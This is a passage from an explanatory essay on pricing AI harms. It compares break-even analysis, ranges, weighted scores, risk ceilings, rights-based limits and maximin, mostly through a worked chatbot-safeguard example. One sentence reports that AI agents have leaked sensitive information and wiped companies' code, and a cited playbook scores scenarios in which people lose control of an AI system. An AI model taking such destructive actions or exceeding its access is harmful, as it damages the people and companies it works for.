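In *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025), Brian Jackson and David Frelinger of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to ways of preventing AI incidents, limiting their damage and responding to them. RAND describes their approach as working out "what must be true" for the benefits of such measures to justify the costs. Jackson and Frelinger based their scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters, with losses ranging from millions of dollars to billions or more.

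RAND published another break-even analysis in March 2026, on research into making AI trustworthy. According to Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering* (2026), a page on a public discussion site, RAND examined whether a major national investment could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

The answer depends on the kind of incident. Suppose a government spends $10 billion on such research. One possible comparison is the 2024 failure of an update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, which crashed Windows computers around the world. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites estimates that the failure cost US firms more than $5 billion and the world about $13 billion.

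| Incident | Loss | What the research must achieve to break even |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike-sized failure, US losses only | $5 billion | Prevent two |
| Disaster costing $1 trillion | $1 trillion | Cut the chance of one by 1 percentage point |
| Disaster as costly to the US as Covid-19 | $16 trillion | Cut the chance of one by 0.06 points |

The required improvement looks easiest for the largest disasters, where it is also hardest to check. If CrowdStrike-sized failures happened every year, a government would notice within a decade whether they had become rarer, but no record could show that the chance of a $16 trillion disaster had fallen by 1 in 1,600.

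### Frequent smaller accidents

Jackson's 2026 paper gives a reason to pay more attention to accidents that can be recorded. It draws on sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems with tightly linked parts, because small failures interact in unforeseen ways. Jackson expects AI agents to make these "normal accidents" more common. Agents have already leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. Each accident might fall far short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could cancel out the benefits of AI.

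He describes four possible futures, all with large benefits from AI. In the best one, accidents are mostly small and local, and AI brings a large net gain. In the second, accidents cost almost as much as AI brings in, and in the third, they cost slightly more. In the worst, they do near-catastrophic damage, often to people and companies that had no part in causing them.

Small differences in cost matter most in the two middle futures. Jackson imagines a country that adopts advanced AI later than its rival but keeps the cost of accidents 5% lower. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year, and accidents cost the early adopter $95 billion and the late adopter $90.25 billion. The early adopter then gains $5 billion a year and the late adopter $9.75 billion. If the late adopter started five years after its rival, its total gain would overtake the rival's about ten years after the rival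 began.

Jackson's example is an illustration rather than a forecast. He assumes that costs stay constant and doesn't consider how gains and losses are divided within a country. But the same arithmetic shows that a small undercount can reverse a conclusion. If accidents cost $103 billion a year, AI brings a net loss of $3 billion. An account that missed 5% of that cost, perhaps by leaving out distress or lost trust, would show a gain of about $2 billion.

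### Does break-even analysis only move the guess?

A critic could object that the chatbot's owner still has to guess. The owner now has to guess whether privacy and the chance of disaster are worth at least $5.80 per user, rather than guessing that they are worth $8.

The objection is weak when the break-even point is far from any plausible value. If the safeguard cost $12 million, the uncounted harms would have to reach only $2 million, or 20 cents per user, to justify it. People who disagree about whether privacy is worth $1 or $5 could all agree to buy the safeguard. If it cost $400 million, the uncounted harms would have to reach $778 million, and probably only someone who put the chance of the very large failure well above 1 in 100 would want it.

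The objection is stronger at $40 million, because reasonable people could put the uncounted harms above or below $58 million. The method lets them see what they disagree about, but the decision still depends on their judgement, so an official who wants the safeguard can simply declare that the harms are large enough.

Presentation can influence that judgement, since the same threshold may sound trivial as "$5.80 per user" and substantial as "$58 million". The burden of proof also matters, because whoever bears it will usually lose when the evidence is poor. A regulator could require the safeguard unless the owner shows that the uncounted harms are below $58 million, or decline to require it unless somebody shows that they are above that figure.

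Break-even analysis stops people from unknowingly treating an unpriced harm as zero, but it doesn't correct a bad estimate of the harm's size. Sinden's study of American pollution rules showed that agencies may also neglect to use it in the close cases where it would help most.

### Ranges instead of single figures

An analyst can also enter a range for each uncertain harm. Suppose the privacy loss is $1–$5 per user and the annual chance of the very large failure is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The chatbot's total harm is then between $37 million and $572 million. The safeguard costs $40 million and would save between $18.5 million and $286 million.

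That range is too wide to settle the decision, but it shows that the result depends more on the chance of failure than on the value placed on privacy. If the chance of failure is 1 in 1,000, the safeguard passes at every privacy value from $1 to $5, while at 1 in 10,000 it fails at all of them. The owner would therefore learn more from an engineer who could narrow down the chance of failure than from another survey about privacy.

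For rare disasters, a set of scenarios can provide the range of losses. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the US government extend its terrorism exercise for insurers to the most severe AI risks. Trout and colleagues make a similar proposal. In April 2026, the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve gathered leading banks to discuss the threats from Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, and Carpenter and colleagues see that meeting as a tacit admission that nobody was ready.

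Ranges and scenarios correct the undercount that comes from relying on past losses, since they can include events that have never happened. They also make it harder to present a guess as a measurement. But a company can quote the low end of a range while a campaigner quotes the high end of the same range. The ends can also mislead because reaching $37 million or $572 million requires every estimate to be at its lowest or highest at once. A range that is too narrow leaves out part of the tail, as some of SaferAI's simulated estimates did.

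### Scores and weights

Multi-criteria analysis replaces money with points. An analyst scores each option on several criteria, such as cost, privacy and safety, multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the criterion's importance, and adds up the results:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Multi-criteria analysis scores dignity or trust separately, so nobody can leave it out merely because it has no price. But the weights given to the criteria work much like prices. Suppose an analyst compares safeguards for a chatbot with 10 million users on cost and privacy. On cost, a free safeguard scores 100 and one that costs $100 million scores 0. On privacy, a safeguard that protects every user scores 100 and one that protects nobody scores 0. If cost has a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3, protecting every user's privacy adds 30 points to the total. Saving about $43 million adds the same number,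 so the analyst has valued privacy at about $4.30 per user. With equal weights, the figure would be $10. People who would refuse to choose between $4.30 and $10 might choose between those weights without realising that they were setting a price.

The scale can also understate a disaster. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) scores 12 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system from 0 to 100 for severity and for persistence. It describes the scales as arbitrary and uses economic impact as a proxy. Arbitrary scales are good enough for sorting scenarios into rough groups, but they are risky to use in a weighted total. If the chatbot's $50 billion failure scored 100 for severity and its $30 million privacy loss scored 20, the failure would count as five times as bad, even though it costs about 1,700 times as much. Using economic impact as a proxy can again undercount harms such as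 a loss of dignity, which may have very little economic impact.

Overlapping criteria, such as "privacy", "trust" and "autonomy", can also lead to the same double counting as overlapping categories of harm.

Experts can also judge safeguards without pricing the harm. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 US-based experts to find the most promising ways to make AI catastrophes less likely. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what the others think. Such a study can draw on knowledge that no database contains. But a government can't determine how much to spend on a measure just from knowing that it is more promising than another, and 24 people from similar backgrounds may all overlook the same harm.

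### Fixed limits on risk

Instead of pricing a harm, a regulator can set a maximum level of risk and require companies to stay below it, however profitable their products are. This prevents large benefits from outweighing a serious danger.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, has proposed a monthly ceiling on risk. But *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that AI, unlike other safety-critical technologies, has no agreed risk thresholds, and argues that the current approach to evaluating AI for military use is heading for a race to the bottom.

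People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can set limits on particular failures instead. According to an essay published by Tech Policy Press, societies may never agree on the probability of extinction but can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits and that financial models should resist manipulation. Inspectors can test for both. Such limits offer less protection against dangers that nobody has foreseen well enough to write a test for.

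A limit on the probability of disaster is much harder to enforce. If the law limited the chance of the chatbot's very large failure to 1 in 10,000 a year, ten years without a failure would be almost no evidence that the owner was complying. Small permitted risks can also add up to a large one. A ceiling of 0.1% a month allows a risk of about 1.2% a year and 11% over ten years. If the ceiling applied to each company separately, the total risk would be higher still.

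A limit also gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it complies, so the company can treat the remaining harm as zero. A strict limit, meanwhile, can cost far more than it saves. Suppose the owner had to spend $90 million a year to lower the chance of the very large failure from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. That would reduce the expected loss by $45 million. The spending would be worthwhile only if the failure were as bad as losing at least $100 billion, twice the estimate, so a regulator who required it would unintentionally be pricing the failure at $100 billion or more.

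The economist Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. A regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed, rather than setting the usual limit on risk. Within those limits, the regulator makes the chance of catastrophe as low as possible, so nobody has to put a price on the catastrophe.

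Under Gan's baseline cap on costs, taking computing power from customers and using it early for safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in the high-risk case, and from 25% to 14% in the lower-risk case. In both cases, this does almost as well as the best plan he tested that also cut capability research. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree on where to get the computing power. These results come from a model that assumes how effective safety research is, so they don't show what a real company would achieve. A cap on costs also doesn't guarantee safety, since a regulator who kept to it in the high-risk case would accept a 51% chance of catastrophe.

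### Rights that are not for sale

Some protections apply regardless of what they cost the company or what the protected person would pay for them. Suppose the chatbot's owner could raise profits by $2 million by publishing 100 teenagers' private confessions, and an analyst valued the harm at $10,000 per teenager, or $1 million in total. The plan would pass a cost-benefit test, but a right to privacy would rule it out. Rights also protect poor people as much as rich ones, which answers part of Bayefsky's objection to pricing dignity.

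The European Union's AI Act uses this approach for a short list of practices. For example, it bans social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, systems that infer workers' emotions. Others have proposed "red lines", things that AI systems should never do or places where nobody should use them. One British proposal that Jackson cites would identify parts of infrastructure where autonomous AI agents would be banned. In a report on discussions in Athens, The Future Society (2026), an AI governance organisation, connects red lines with the handling of AI incidents. It also describes a dispute over whether incident management should be precautionary or only react after harm has happened. Red lines are useful mainly to supporters of precaution, because they allow a regulator to act before anyone can measure the damage.

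Rights work less well against risks. Any chatbot that stores conversations has some chance of leaking them, so an absolute right not to face that risk would ban every such chatbot. Lawmakers usually require "reasonable" security instead, and deciding what is reasonable means weighing the cost of a safeguard against the harm it prevents. The exceptions in the AI Act involve a similar judgement, which legislators made once instead of leaving it to each company.

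A harm that matches no recognised right can also be left out of the decision. If reliance on AI gradually erodes what a society knows, it may not violate any individual's rights. Even a clear right may do little if people can't enforce it, as most of the TransUnion claimants discovered. And a right that is expensive to protect can use up money that would have prevented a greater harm elsewhere, which nobody will notice if the rule forbids comparing the two harms.

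### Choosing the least bad worst case

When nobody knows the probabilities, a decision-maker can choose the option whose worst result is least bad. Economists call this the maximin rule. It prevents an analyst from dismissing a disaster by guessing that it is extremely unlikely.

Some proposals for national AI policy come close to judging policies by their worst case alone. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence, whatever course the technology takes. They also want to keep as many options open as possible, so they don't rely only on the worst case. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) is also milder than its title suggests. It urges leaders to be ready to adapt their plans and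 to judge competing strategies "with humility and caution".

The chatbot example shows what the strict rule leaves out. Suppose the safeguard halves the probability of the very large failure but leaves its size unchanged.

| Option | Year without the failure | Year with the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the chatbot without the safeguard | +$8 million | −$49,992 million |
| Run it with the safeguard | −$6 million | −$50,006 million |
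| Withdraw it | $0 | $0 |

The rule favours withdrawing the chatbot, as does the full cost-benefit analysis. But if the chatbot had to stay, the rule would reject the safeguard, even though it halves the chance of a $50 billion disaster. This is because the rule ignores probabilities, and the safeguard's cost makes the worst year $14 million worse.

The rule can also be far too cautious. If the chatbot brought $40 billion in benefits a year instead of $60 million, a year with the failure would still end in a loss of about $10 billion. The rule would therefore require withdrawing it, giving up $40 billion every year to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of that loss.

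Even the zeros in the last row are questionable, because some users might have died without the chatbot's medical advice and others might move to a more dangerous competitor. If an analyst imagined that competitor causing a $60 billion failure, withdrawing the chatbot would have the worst possible outcome, and the rule would require keeping it running, however unlikely that failure was.
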